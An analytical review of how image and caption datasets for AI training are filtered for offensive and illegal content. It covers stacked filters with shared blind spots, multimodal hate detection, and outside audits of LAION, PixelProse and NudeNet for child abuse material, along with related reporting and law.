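Feng, Sun and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of filter to *MMDialog*, a much larger dataset than MPChat. They collected 1.08 million social media conversations with pictures, averaging 4.56 turns each, and removed those with "explicit offensive words". At p = 1%, a conversation of that length would have a 4.5% chance of removal. They don't report how many conversations the filter removed, or how much offensive text without explicit words remained.

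### Learned classifiers

A learned toxicity classifier is trained on examples that people have labelled. It scores a whole passage, so it can detect patterns that aren't visible in any single word, and training on better examples can improve it. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that extra training on the statements in their dataset improved existing classifiers by 7% to 19% on three sets of subtle hate speech written by people.

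Classifiers still miss a lot of harmful text. Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective on 491 web pages labelled by experts, and it caught 51% of the harmful ones. The test included misinformation and other harms that Perspective wasn't built to detect. Their own classifier, HarmFormer, caught 81% of harmful pages in a different test, with labels from GPT-4o. It caught 88% of the sexual pages but only 44% of the hateful or violent ones, so it shares the main weakness of the Shutterstock list.

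Different classifiers also flag different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that one toxicity classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and another flagged 2,155, but the two sets shared only about 950 sentences. The choice of classifier is therefore somewhat arbitrary, like the choice of word list.

Most classifiers don't solve the problem of context either. All the classifiers in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of toxicity labels, score a comment without the one it replies to, so they would score "So true" on those two words alone.

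Baheti and colleagues built a classifier that uses the earlier comments in a thread. Its F1 score on replies was 0.67, compared with 0.61 for one that classified each comment alone. But it also scored higher on the first comment in a thread (0.74 compared with 0.60), which has no earlier comments. At least part of its advantage must therefore come from something else, probably its previous training on Reddit conversations.

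*Apertus* (2025), an open language model project, used classifiers to score the toxicity of web pages in nine languages and removed the most toxic 5% in each. Removing a fixed share avoids choosing a threshold for every language, but it removes too much where toxic pages are rare and too little where they are common.

*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for cleaning training data, first scores each text with Detoxify, the classifier that DataComp used for captions. In an example configuration, the toolkit accepts text that scores below 0.1, rejects text above 0.5, and can send anything in between to a larger language model. This saves computing time, but insults, especially subtle ones, may score below 0.1 and never reach the larger model.

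### The human check in MMChat

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered *MMChat*, a dataset of Chinese social media conversations about pictures, using a word list, an offensive-language classifier and human reviewers. Automatic rules, including the word list and classifier, cut 32.4 million conversations to about 121,000, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety.

Annotators then checked 100,000 of the remaining conversations. They judged whether the pictures were suitable, the text was free of offensive content, and the conversation was closely related to the pictures. 19,900 passed all three checks.

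Human reviewers also miss some material because people don't always agree about what is offensive. In the study by Baheti and colleagues, agreement between the workers was only 0.42 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Requiring several reviewers to pass each conversation would catch more, at a higher cost.

Zheng and colleagues don't report how many of the 80,100 rejected conversations failed because of offensive text. Many probably failed because they drifted from the picture, which is common in casual conversation. The researchers planned to release the individual judgements, and anyone with that data could count the offensive conversations that got past both the word list and the classifier.

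## Do stacked filters miss the same items?

Every layer in RedCaps and MPChat lets some harmful material through. Stacking works well only if the layers miss different items, so that one catches what another lets through. Neither team measured whether their layers missed the same items.

### The case for layering

Take 10,000 harmful items and three filters that each miss 10% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the first filter leaves 1,000 items, the second leaves 100 and the third leaves 10. Three mediocre filters together catch 99.9%. For N harmful items and miss rates m₁, m₂ and m₃:

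items left = N × m₁ × m₂ × m₃

Stacking filters is attractive because adding two cheap filters is usually much easier than improving one filter from 90% to 99.9%. People make the same argument in other fields. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that five independent safety techniques, each with a 1% chance of failing, have a one in ten billion chance of all failing. The paper's main concern is that real techniques may fail together.

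### A blind spot that every layer shares

Now suppose that 5% of the harmful items, 500 of them, are of a kind that none of the three filters can detect. Each filter still misses 10% overall, so testing it alone would give the same result as before. It misses all 500 undetectable items and 500 of the other 9,500. After three filters, the number left is:

500 + 9,500 × (500 / 9,500)³ ≈ 501

| Filters so far | Left, unrelated mistakes | Left, shared blind spot | Latest filter removed, unrelated mistakes | Latest filter removed, shared blind spot |
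|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 526 | 900 | 474 |
| 3 | 10 | 501 | 90 | 25 |
| 4 | 1 | 500 | 9 | 1 |

A builder normally sees only the number of items removed, which is misleading. The third filter removes 90 harmful items in one case and 25 in the other. The dataset with 25 removals has 50 times as many harmful items left, though a builder could take the lower number as a sign of cleaner data.

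A blind spot doesn't have to be total to matter. Suppose each filter misses 2% of the easier half of the items and 18% of the harder half, which still averages 10%. Three filters then leave about 29 items instead of 10, nearly all from the harder half. For two filters, the general rule is:

share that both miss = m₁ × m₂ + c

Here c is the covariance between the two filters' misses. It is positive when items that are hard for one filter tend to be hard for the other.

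### Why filters fail together

The over-18 tags, the image classifier and the word list, whose entries are mostly sexual, make up three of the four layers in RedCaps, and all three mainly target sexual content. A spiteful caption in ordinary words under a photograph of someone's garden would pass all three. Only the fourth layer, the choice of communities, makes such posts less likely. A better nudity classifier wouldn't help, because the photograph contains no nudity.

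Filters with the same target can also share errors because they were built from the same models or similar training data. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes five established detectors of NSFW images, three of which rely on the image-and-text model CLIP. One of these measures how close an image is to 17 phrases for NSFW concepts. If CLIP represents a harmful picture and a harmless one almost identically, no classifier that works only from CLIP's output can separate them. A fourth detector uses the same network as the RedCaps classifier and was trained on images from a similar scraper.

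Someone building a dataset could easily stack two related filters without noticing. For example, DataComp's classifier and LAION's both use CLIP and share training images. If both were run, the second filter would probably catch much less extra material than their separate test results suggest.

Studies of other tasks support this concern. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found correlated errors among different models that predict house prices, classify images or classify text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests, covering 349 models, and 60% on another, covering 71. Those rates are roughly double the paper's baselines or higher. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models.

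These percentages don't carry over to yes-or-no filters, because two such filters always agree when both are wrong. The relevant measure for filtering is how often both are wrong about the same item. Very different systems can still miss the same items, as Q16 and GPT-4V did with 58 hateful images in UnsafeBench.

### Harmless picture, harmless caption

Filters that check images and captions separately can't single out pairs that, like the elephant and its caption, are offensive only in combination. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, illustrate this with a skunk and a compliment:

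| | "Love the way you smell today" | "Skunks have a very particular smell" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a skunk | mean | harmless |
| Picture of roses | harmless | harmless |

An image filter can remove only whole rows of this table, and a text filter can remove only whole columns, so removing the one mean pair also removes at least one harmless pair. Adding more filters of either kind doesn't change this.

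Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a test around such cases. They narrowed more than a million images from public social media groups to about 46,000 candidate memes, discarding any with slurs because those could be identified from the words alone. Trained annotators rebuilt the memes with licensed stock photographs and rated how hateful they were. For each hateful meme, the annotators looked for a replacement picture or caption that would make it harmless. The final set contained 10,000 memes, which took an average of 27 minutes of work each.

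Half of the test memes are hateful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Method (2020) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image only, two versions | 52% and 53% |
| Text only | 62.8% |
| Average of separate image and text scores | 63.2% |
| Best model that read image and text together | 69.5% |
| People | 84.7% |

The third row is the closest to a stack of separate filters, and it beats text alone by only 0.4 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. The test exaggerates the problem for ordinary data because 40% of its memes are hateful only when the image and text are combined. Nobody has measured the share of such memes in a dataset like RedCaps, but it is surely far lower.

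Models trained specifically for the task are almost as accurate as people. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with an open model that was right 63.4% of the time without special training. Training it on the correct labels raised this to 75.6%. Accuracy reached 81.9% when the model was first trained on background knowledge about each training meme, which software agents had compiled from Wikipedia. A final round of training on the memes where its predictions were least certain raised accuracy to 83.5%. The training memes came from the same collection as the test memes, so the model may do worse on Reddit posts.

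General-purpose models are less reliable without such training. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested leading models on 354 memes from another collection, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, classified 78.8% correctly. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 8,187 pairs of real images and written queries. One pair suggests self-harm by combining a rooftop with a remark about wondering what falling feels like. Accuracy was about 90% when the image and the text were each clearly unsafe, but 20% to 55% when each was safe alone and the combination was unsafe. In 34% of the errors on the combination, the model had judged both the image and the text correctly on their own.

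Pictures that are safe individually can also be unsafe together. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) joined such pictures into single images and found that four commercial moderation services caught between 10% and 30% of the unsafe combinations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 71%. RedCaps avoids the problem by taking only the first image of each post, but an MPChat persona is a set of pictures, and the MPChat team doesn't describe checking any set as a whole.

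Gemini's result shows that one model judging everything together can find much of what separate filters miss. But Gemini also wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe combinations, so in data where harmful combinations are rare, almost everything it flagged would be harmless. The models in these tests date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Hateful captions beside acceptable images

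In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) measured how many hateful captions remain after image filtering. They studied LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, where each image has a score from LAION's NSFW classifier. LAION recommends removing images that score 0.5 or more.

The team took 12.8 million captions, 100,000 from each of the dataset's 128 files, and ran them through *pysentimiento*, a free text classifier trained to detect misogyny and racism. It gives three scores from 0 to 1: whether a caption is hateful, whether it targets specific people, and whether it is aggressive. The table shows the share of captions that scored above 0.5:

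| Type of caption | Beside images with an NSFW score of 0.5 or more | Beside images with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 6.25% | 0.24% |
| Targeted | 2.71% | 0.03% |
| Aggressive | 0.22% | 0.00% |

Hateful captions were about 26 times as common beside NSFW images, so removing those images also removes some hate. But far more images score below 0.5, and even a low rate among them adds up. The overall rate of hateful captions was 0.344%, which is enough to work out the share s of images that scored 0.5 or more:

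6.25% × s + 0.24% × (1 − s) = 0.344%, so s ≈ 1.7%

Captions of NSFW images therefore account for about 0.11 percentage points of the 0.344%, and captions of images that the filter keeps account for the other 0.24. **An image-only filter would leave in roughly 70% of the hateful captions**, or about 5 million in a dataset of 2.1 billion pairs.

The image and caption scores were also only weakly correlated. Across individual pairs, the image's NSFW score had a correlation of 0.227 with the caption's hateful score, 0.215 with its targeted score and 0.076 with its aggressive score, where 1 would be a perfect match. Birhane and colleagues read some of the captions and found that some inoffensive images had extremely toxic captions, including some about sexual violence against women. They recommend filtering both images and text, and publishing the raw scores so that users can set their own thresholds.

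Nobody labelled the 12.8 million captions by hand, and the text classifier makes mistakes. The paper gives two examples of high-scoring captions, and neither is plainly hate speech: one is a political headline about immigrants and taxes, and the other seems to describe sadomasochistic pornography. If the classifier often mistakes descriptions of pornography for hate, the 6.25% figure is too high, and the link between NSFW images and hateful captions is weaker than it appears in the table. An image filter would then catch an even smaller share of the captions that are actually hateful.

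The paper's other main finding is that hateful captions were more common in LAION-2B-en than in the earlier and smaller LAION-400M, where the rate was 0.298%. The rate in LAION-2B-en was 15% higher, but the paper gives the increase as 12%, a cautious figure based on the nearest ends of the two confidence intervals. One possible reason is that LAION had loosened its requirement for how well a caption must match its image.

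### Removing an image if any detector flags it

MONET is a good test of stacking because it combines a vetted list with three detectors. Aubin and colleagues report how many images each step removed:

| Step | Images removed | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pool | | 121.1 million |
| Keep LAION images only if they are in the vetted re-release | 1.29 million | 119.8 million |
| Remove any image that at least one of three detectors flags | 1.19 million | 118.6 million |

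The vetted list is the more valuable kind of layer because it adds other people's checks, which don't depend on MONET's own detectors. Aubin and colleagues also rely on it to remove CSAM. But the list covers only images from LAION. About 44 million of the real photographs in the finished dataset come from other sources, and the paper describes no equivalent check for them.

The three detectors are Falcon, Bumble's detector and one that the team's company, Jasper, built for internal use. Removing an image if any of them flags it can never catch less than the best detector does alone. How much more it catches depends on the overlap. Falcon appears to be the "Falconsai" model that caught 41% of UnsafeBench's sexual images in the test by Panchal and colleagues. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the other two each catch 80%:

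- If all the misses are unrelated, the three together catch 1 − 0.59 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 98%.
- If the other two miss the same images and Falcon catches none of those, the three together catch only 80%.

Aubin and colleagues justify the rule by saying the detectors fail in complementary ways, which may be true. They don't report how many images each detector flagged or how many images more than one detector flagged, so readers can't check this. Outsiders can't easily reconstruct the counts because the release leaves out the removed images.

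False alarms accumulate under this rule. If three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless images, together they could wrongly flag up to 3%. In MONET, the three detectors together removed just under 1% of the images they checked, so false alarms also made up less than 1% of those images.

All three detectors look only at images. MONET keeps the original web captions where they exist, and the paper describes no filter for them. Its final version includes 46.3 million images from LAION. If 0.24% of their captions are hateful, as Birhane and colleagues' figures suggest, that is about 111,000 captions. The real number could be quite different, because MONET selected for large and attractive pictures. Users can avoid the web captions by training only on the AI-written captions for each image.

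### What the MONET audit can show

After filtering, Aubin and colleagues searched for anything the detectors had missed. They used DINOv2, a model that gives similar pictures similar numerical descriptions, to find the remaining images most like a small seed set of NSFW images. Someone then looked at the 100 closest matches and found nothing harmful.

This kind of search is an efficient way to find more examples of something already known. If the pool still contained many pictures very similar to the seeds, they should have been among the nearest neighbours. A random sample of the same size would probably miss them because they are so rare.

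The search reveals little about anything that doesn't resemble a seed. The paper doesn't give the number of seeds or their origin. If they were typical pornography, or images that the detectors had already flagged, the audit tested the filters on the material they handle best. A painted nude or a hateful symbol could be far from every seed and never appear in the results. The main reason for the search was to find out whether the filters share a blind spot, and the audit can't rule that out.

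It also can't show what share of the images left after filtering were harmful. The description doesn't make clear whether reviewers looked at 100 neighbours for each of the 20 seeds or 100 in total, so they saw at most 2,000 of the 118.6 million images. Even if those 2,000 had been a random sample, finding nothing harmful would be compatible with up to about 219,000 harmful images in the pool. Finding nothing in a random sample of 50,000, the size RedCaps used, would have lowered that limit to about 8,750.

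### Estimating what two detectors both missed

The overlap between the items two detectors find gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace this method to an 1896 estimate of the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and point out that it works for any search by two or more people or agents. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions using it to estimate the number of faults in a large piece of software.

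Let a be the number of harmful images that both detectors found, b the number that only the first found, and c the number that only the second found. If the detectors work independently, the first should catch the same share of the second's finds as of all harmful images. That share is a / (a + c), which serves as an estimate of the first detector's recall. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which used the method to count unregistered deaths, gives the resulting formula:

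harmful images that both missed ≈ b × c / a

The formula should include only images that are actually harmful. When 99% of flagged images are false alarms, as in RedCaps, reviewers first have to check a sample from each of the three groups.

The formula fails when the detectors share a blind spot. Here it is applied to the 10,000 harmful items from the earlier example, with two detectors that each miss 10%:

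| | Unrelated misses | Shared blind spot of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both found (a) | 8,100 | 8,526 |
| Only the first found (b) | 900 | 474 |
| Only the second found (c) | 900 | 474 |
| Estimate of what both missed | 100 | 26 |
| True number that both missed | 100 | 526 |

When the two detectors share a blind spot, the estimate is 20 times too low. They agree on more images, which makes both look more thorough than they are. In effect, the method counts only the 9,500 items they can detect.

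Researchers who count diseases and deaths face the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that the estimate is too low when appearing in one source makes a case more likely to appear in the other, and recommends using at least three sources so that researchers can assess this dependence. In the Bohol study, two sources were so closely linked that the researchers merged them before comparing them with church records. A dataset builder could similarly merge the results of two CLIP-based detectors and compare them with those of a very different method. Adding a third source still wouldn't reveal images that none of the three can detect.

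Reddit's over-18 tags would be a good second source because they come from people rather than from image analysis. But RedCaps dropped the tagged posts before running its classifier, so nobody knows how many of them the classifier would also have flagged. Running both filters on the same posts before deleting any would have measured the overlap with little extra computing. The resulting estimate of missed material would probably still be too low, because moderators and classifiers both catch blatant pornography easily and can both miss a mildly revealing photograph, but it would give a rough minimum.

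## What have outside audits found in larger datasets?

Outside audits have found pornography, obscene captions and a small number of illegal images in datasets up to several hundred times the size of RedCaps. Most of these audits examined open crawls of the web, where nobody had chosen the communities and the images had no over-18 tags, so they are better evidence about unsorted web data than about the four-layer scheme.

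The best-studied crawls come from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets for AI research. LAION tried to remove illegal images but kept legal pornography. It published a classifier's output for each image so that users could decide what to leave out. An audit of a full LAION dataset therefore examines the data before users do this filtering.

### Pornography in LAION-400M

*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) examined LAION-400M soon after its release. The dataset contains about 414 million images with their alt-text, from pages crawled between 2014 and 2021.

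The team typed harmless words into a public search tool for the dataset. Words for relatives, nationalities and ethnic groups often returned pornography, some of it showing sexual violence. These results don't measure how common pornography is in the dataset, because the tool returns whatever its model ranks as the closest match, and that model has its own biases.

The team therefore also counted captions. It found every caption containing one of three words, then checked whether the caption or the image's web address contained any of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot". The last three columns show how LAION's classifier had labelled the images with a listed term:

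| Word in the caption | Captions | With a listed term | Labelled "NSFW" | Labelled "unsure" | Labelled "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Desi" (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 1% | 19% | 79% |
| "Nun" | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| "Latina" | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 9% | 54% | 38% |

Birhane and colleagues conclude that LAION's labels are unreliable, which may be true, but their test can't establish it. They used a simple string match, and if that counted parts of words, "hot" would also match "photo" and "hotel", which are common in web addresses. A listing for an adult-sized nun costume would count too. The team also found many harmless images with obscene captions, which an image classifier would be right to label "unlikely". To settle the question, someone would have had to look at a sample of the images.

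The audit is consistent with LAION's earlier estimate that less than 1% of the dataset was NSFW, because the three words appear in only about 89,000 captions, or 0.02% of the total. Pornography can be rare overall and still make up a large share of the images whose captions contain words for particular groups of women. A single rate for what remains after filtering, like the 20 per million estimated for RedCaps, would not show this concentration.

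The audit also found a problem with LAION's filter for matching images to captions, which was not a safety filter. It kept a pair only if CLIP, a model that compares images with text, gave it a similarity score of at least 0.3. Birhane and colleagues tested CLIP on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption calling her an astronaut scored 0.28, while one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION's rule would have dropped the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. The team chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But MPChat also used a model to drop persona sentences that didn't match their pictures, and any filter of this kind could favour stereotypes in the same way.

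### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the successor to LAION-400M, contains 5.85 billion links to images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory study, found that some of these links led to child sexual abuse material. The study found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The other 2,218 aren't necessarily false alarms, because confirmation wasn't always possible.

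The team did this without holding or viewing any of the images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. It relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose analysts can examine such material, then checked the matches. The team also used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, to flag images that might be abusive but weren't on any list of known abuse images.

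The 1,008 confirmed images are about one in 5.8 million links. A random sample of 50,000, the size the RedCaps team checked, would have less than a 1% chance of containing one of them. Sampling can estimate how much ordinary pornography is left in a dataset, but it is almost useless for something this rare.

### Why the Stanford count is a minimum

In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel said the team started with the entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe. They did this because checking the whole dataset at PhotoDNA's default limit of five images per second would have taken 37 years. However, an illegal image that the classifier wrongly scored as safe was much less likely to be checked. The team later widened the search but still put only a small part of the dataset through PhotoDNA.

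Two other things reduced the count: hash matching misses unlisted images, and about 30% of the links that the team tried no longer worked. If N is the number of illegal images originally in the dataset, then roughly:

images found = N × share in the part searched × share with a working link × share that the tools recognise

Each share is below one, so the count must be lower than N. If the shares were 80%, 70% and 60%, for example, a search would find 336 of 1,000 images.

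Correcting for dead links alone would raise the count by about 43%, if illegal images disappear at the same rate as others. They probably disappear faster, because child protection groups work to get them taken down. Thiel guessed that the dataset had contained two to five times what the study found, but he called this a gut feeling, and nobody has tested it.

LAION tried to catch illegal images by having a model compare each picture with a set of keywords. Thiel told Hendrix that some of the keywords made little sense, because they named legal concepts that a model can't detect in a picture. He thought LAION could have removed every known illegal image by working with a child safety organisation while assembling the data.

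### LAION's reply and Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. In its first statement, LAION (2023) stressed that the datasets contained links and no images, that it had developed its own filters for illegal content, and that the withdrawal was temporary.

LAION (2024) later complained that it had heard about the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first. But 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such a problem in public chats as early as 2021.

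Many people had copies of the old version of the dataset. If LAION had deleted only the offending links, anyone with a copy could have identified them by comparing the two versions. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time.

The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024. LAION compared hashes of its own images with 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them taken down. It also used hashes that Thiel supplied. Because LAION had computed its own hashes in early 2023, it could do all this without opening a single suspect link. It removed 2,236 links:

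| Source of the hashes | Links matched |
|---|---|
| C3P | 1,129 |
| IWF | 18 |
| Stanford | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each link once | 2,236 |

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to material its partners knew about. It says many of the links are probably dead and rejects claims that there were many thousands.

The actual number of illegal images in LAION-5B could be higher, because this count excludes unlisted images and altered copies of listed ones, which LAION's cryptographic hashes couldn't match. Stanford supplied 3,114 hashes, but only 1,714 links matched them. LAION doesn't explain the difference, but some files may have changed or been unavailable when it computed its hashes. Dead links still matter because model builders may have downloaded the images while the links worked.

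The overlap between the lists suggests that more links remained. Between 607 and 625 links must have matched both C3P's hashes and Stanford's. Putting those figures into the formula for two detectors, b × c / a, gives a very rough estimate of 900 links that neither list caught. Stanford sent its finds to C3P for checking, so the lists aren't independent, which would make the estimate too low. Stanford's list may also include images that weren't illegal, which would make the estimate too high.

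LAION released two versions of the cleaned dataset:

- The "research" version also leaves out images with a very high unsafe score if their text contains keywords that child protection organisations recommended. This removed 65 million entries, or 1.1%.
- The "research-safe" version leaves out everything with an unsafe score above 0.45, to get rid of most pornography. This removed 176 million entries, or 3%.

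Most of the known illegal images had very high unsafe scores, so an ordinary pornography filter would have removed most of them, but not all. LAION writes that no match scored below the cut-off for its "research" version, but in its log of the work it mentions 92 samples from Stanford that scored below it. LAION concludes that filters alone are not reliable enough and recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web obtain hash lists from expert organisations.

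Thiel thought deleting known links was not enough, and suggested removing all explicit images or all images of children. Removing all images of children would be hard. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, labelled 10,000 web images that software had identified as showing people, then tested how well existing tools could find the ones with children. The most sensitive method combined Amazon's age estimates from faces with a language model that read the captions. It found 75.3% of the images with children and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the rest. In many of the images the face tool missed, the child's face was hidden or only partly visible.

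### PixelProse and the unchecked RedCaps images

One outside project reused part of RedCaps and checked for illegal images, but it did not check the images from RedCaps. In *From Pixels to Prose*, Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024) built PixelProse, a set of more than 16 million web images with detailed captions written by Google's Gemini model. About 9.1 million images came from CC12M, an earlier collection of web images with alt-text. Another 6.2 million came from CommonPool, the crawl behind DataComp, and nearly 1.2 million came from RedCaps.

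The team ran only the CommonPool images through PhotoDNA. It removed all 92 matches, though it thought they were probably false alarms because Gemini's built-in safeguards, which cover child safety, hadn't flagged the same images.

That is weak evidence, since nobody outside Google knows how many abuse images those safeguards miss. The match rate somewhat supports the team's view. It is about 15 per million, compared with 0.55 suspected images per million in LAION-5B, even though CommonPool's builders had already filtered out pornography with a low threshold. But the Stanford team put only a small part of LAION-5B through PhotoDNA, so its rate is too low for a fair comparison. An organisation such as C3P could have settled the question by examining the 92 images, but the paper doesn't mention such a review.

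Singla and colleagues did not run PhotoDNA on PixelProse's other two sources, CC12M and RedCaps, because they said commercial tools had already screened them for CSAM. This doesn't fit their description of RedCaps, which mentions only the NSFW tags and a free pornography classifier. CC12M's builders did use commercial tools, but to detect pornography and profanity. The RedCaps images in PixelProse did pass through Gemini, but the paper doesn't report how many Gemini blocked, so PixelProse provides no real evidence on whether RedCaps contains illegal images.

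PixelProse provides a rare measurement of offensive text in already filtered data. The team scored captions with Detoxify, the toxicity classifier that DataComp used. At a threshold of 0.2, Detoxify flagged 0.75% of the original captions and 0.13% of those generated by Gemini. Only about 7% of the images came from RedCaps, and the paper doesn't report rates by source, so the rate for RedCaps could be quite different.

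### Illegal images in a filter's own training data

Dataset builders remove pornography with nudity detectors, which are themselves trained on large collections of nude images. Those collections can also contain child sexual abuse material. The NudeNet dataset, for example, has more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked it with image matching and manual review. The charity found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be sexual abuse or other harmful material involving minors, according to its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. More than 120 showed victims who had been identified or were otherwise known to the charity.

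Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, had offered the NudeNet dataset for six years, since June 2019. C3P sent the site a removal notice, and the identified images are no longer available there. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier.

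Several of the projects described earlier filtered or labelled pictures with the NudeNet classifier. Builders can download the model without its training images, but someone who downloads those images to train a better filter may unknowingly commit an offence.

The rates from these three audits differ enormously:

| Images checked | Total size | Suspected | Suspected per million |
|---|---|---|---|
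| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | 3,226 | 0.55 |
| CommonPool images in PixelProse | 6.2 million | 92 | 15 |
| NudeNet dataset | 700,000 | about 680 | about 970 |

Part of the difference comes from what the datasets contain, because NudeNet's compilers deliberately collected sexual images and a general crawl mostly contains other things. The rest comes from how each audit worked. C3P analysed a small collection with its own image-matching technology and staff who could look at the results, while Stanford could check only part of a huge collection. C3P's count is also a minimum, because it didn't search for abuse images it had never seen before.

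No comparable audit seems to exist of the scraped images that trained the RedCaps and MPChat classifier.

### Amazon's reports

Commercial AI companies rarely let outsiders examine their training data, so what is known about it comes mainly from their own reports. Amazon made by far the most of these reports, with hundreds of thousands in 2025 of suspected CSAM in data gathered for AI training, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), The Star's reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Amazon said it had removed the material before training. It sent the reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects them for US law enforcement.

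NCMEC's count of AI-related reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* shows that the many people who took this as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images were mostly wrong. Amazon made 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025, all for matches between its training data and hashes of known abuse images, not for generated images. NCMEC's reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for several different reasons.

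Many of the matches were probably wrong. Amazon told Bloomberg that it used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives. Users of perceptual hashing tools choose how close two fingerprints must be to count as a match, and a looser threshold matches more unrelated pictures.

Even a tiny false match rate produces many reports at this scale. If all 92 of PixelProse's matches were false, the rate was about 15 per million, and scanning 26 billion images at that rate would produce 380,000 false matches. Amazon hasn't published how many images it scanned or how many of the matches were correct, so outsiders can't calculate the precision of its scan or the share of its data that was illegal.

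A loose limit can make sense for cleaning a dataset, but it is a poor basis for reports to a child protection agency. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports were "inactionable" because they contained almost nothing about where the material came from. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports also didn't include the file or its hash. Amazon replied that it had obtained the data from external sources and didn't have those details. Amazon could probably have used the loose limit to decide what to remove and a stricter one, or a human check, to decide what to report.

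Companies other than Amazon reported far less, and NCMEC described their numbers as very small, according to The Star. Google and OpenAI said that scans of their training data had found potential CSAM, which they reported. Meta said it searched its data but wouldn't say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it searched and had reported none. The difference could come from cleaner data, stricter matching limits or smaller scans, but the published figures don't show which.

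### Why audits are rare

The law is the main obstacle to searching for illegal images. Thiel told Hendrix that researchers in the United States aren't allowed to search for abuse material, and an article in the AI Incident Database explains that most American institutions can't legally view it to verify a finding. Stanford could do its study because it already had access to PhotoDNA and C3P agreed to examine the matches. Other researchers would need similar partners to repeat the work on another dataset.

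Recent British legislation does little for people who audit datasets, though it helps those who test models. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* acknowledges that companies have faced serious legal risk when testing whether an AI system can produce abuse images. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force in June, according to the law firm DWF's summary, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Act lets ministers authorise organisations to run such tests, and the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* indicates that AI developers and charities like the IWF are the likely candidates.

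The memorandum defines testing as finding out whether a technology can create illegal material or help someone create it. It doesn't mention searching a collection for illegal images. Possessing abuse images remains an offence, as the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms, so a dataset auditor without special permission is probably in the same legal position as before.

A US Senate bill, the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, would require NIST to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in scraped training data. Companies that followed the framework would be protected from lawsuits over that work, unless they had acted recklessly or with gross negligence. Two senators introduced the bill in July 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee.

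The bill would protect commercial AI developers and people who specialise in collecting or preparing training data. An academic who audits someone else's dataset seems to fall outside both groups. The bill could therefore make it safer for builders to check their own data, but it would do less for independent audits.

Better tools may reduce the need for auditors to handle images. In November, OpenAI (2026) published documentation for a classifier that detects CSAM. Unlike hash matching, it could flag abuse images that nobody has catalogued. Someone with legal authority would still have to confirm its findings.

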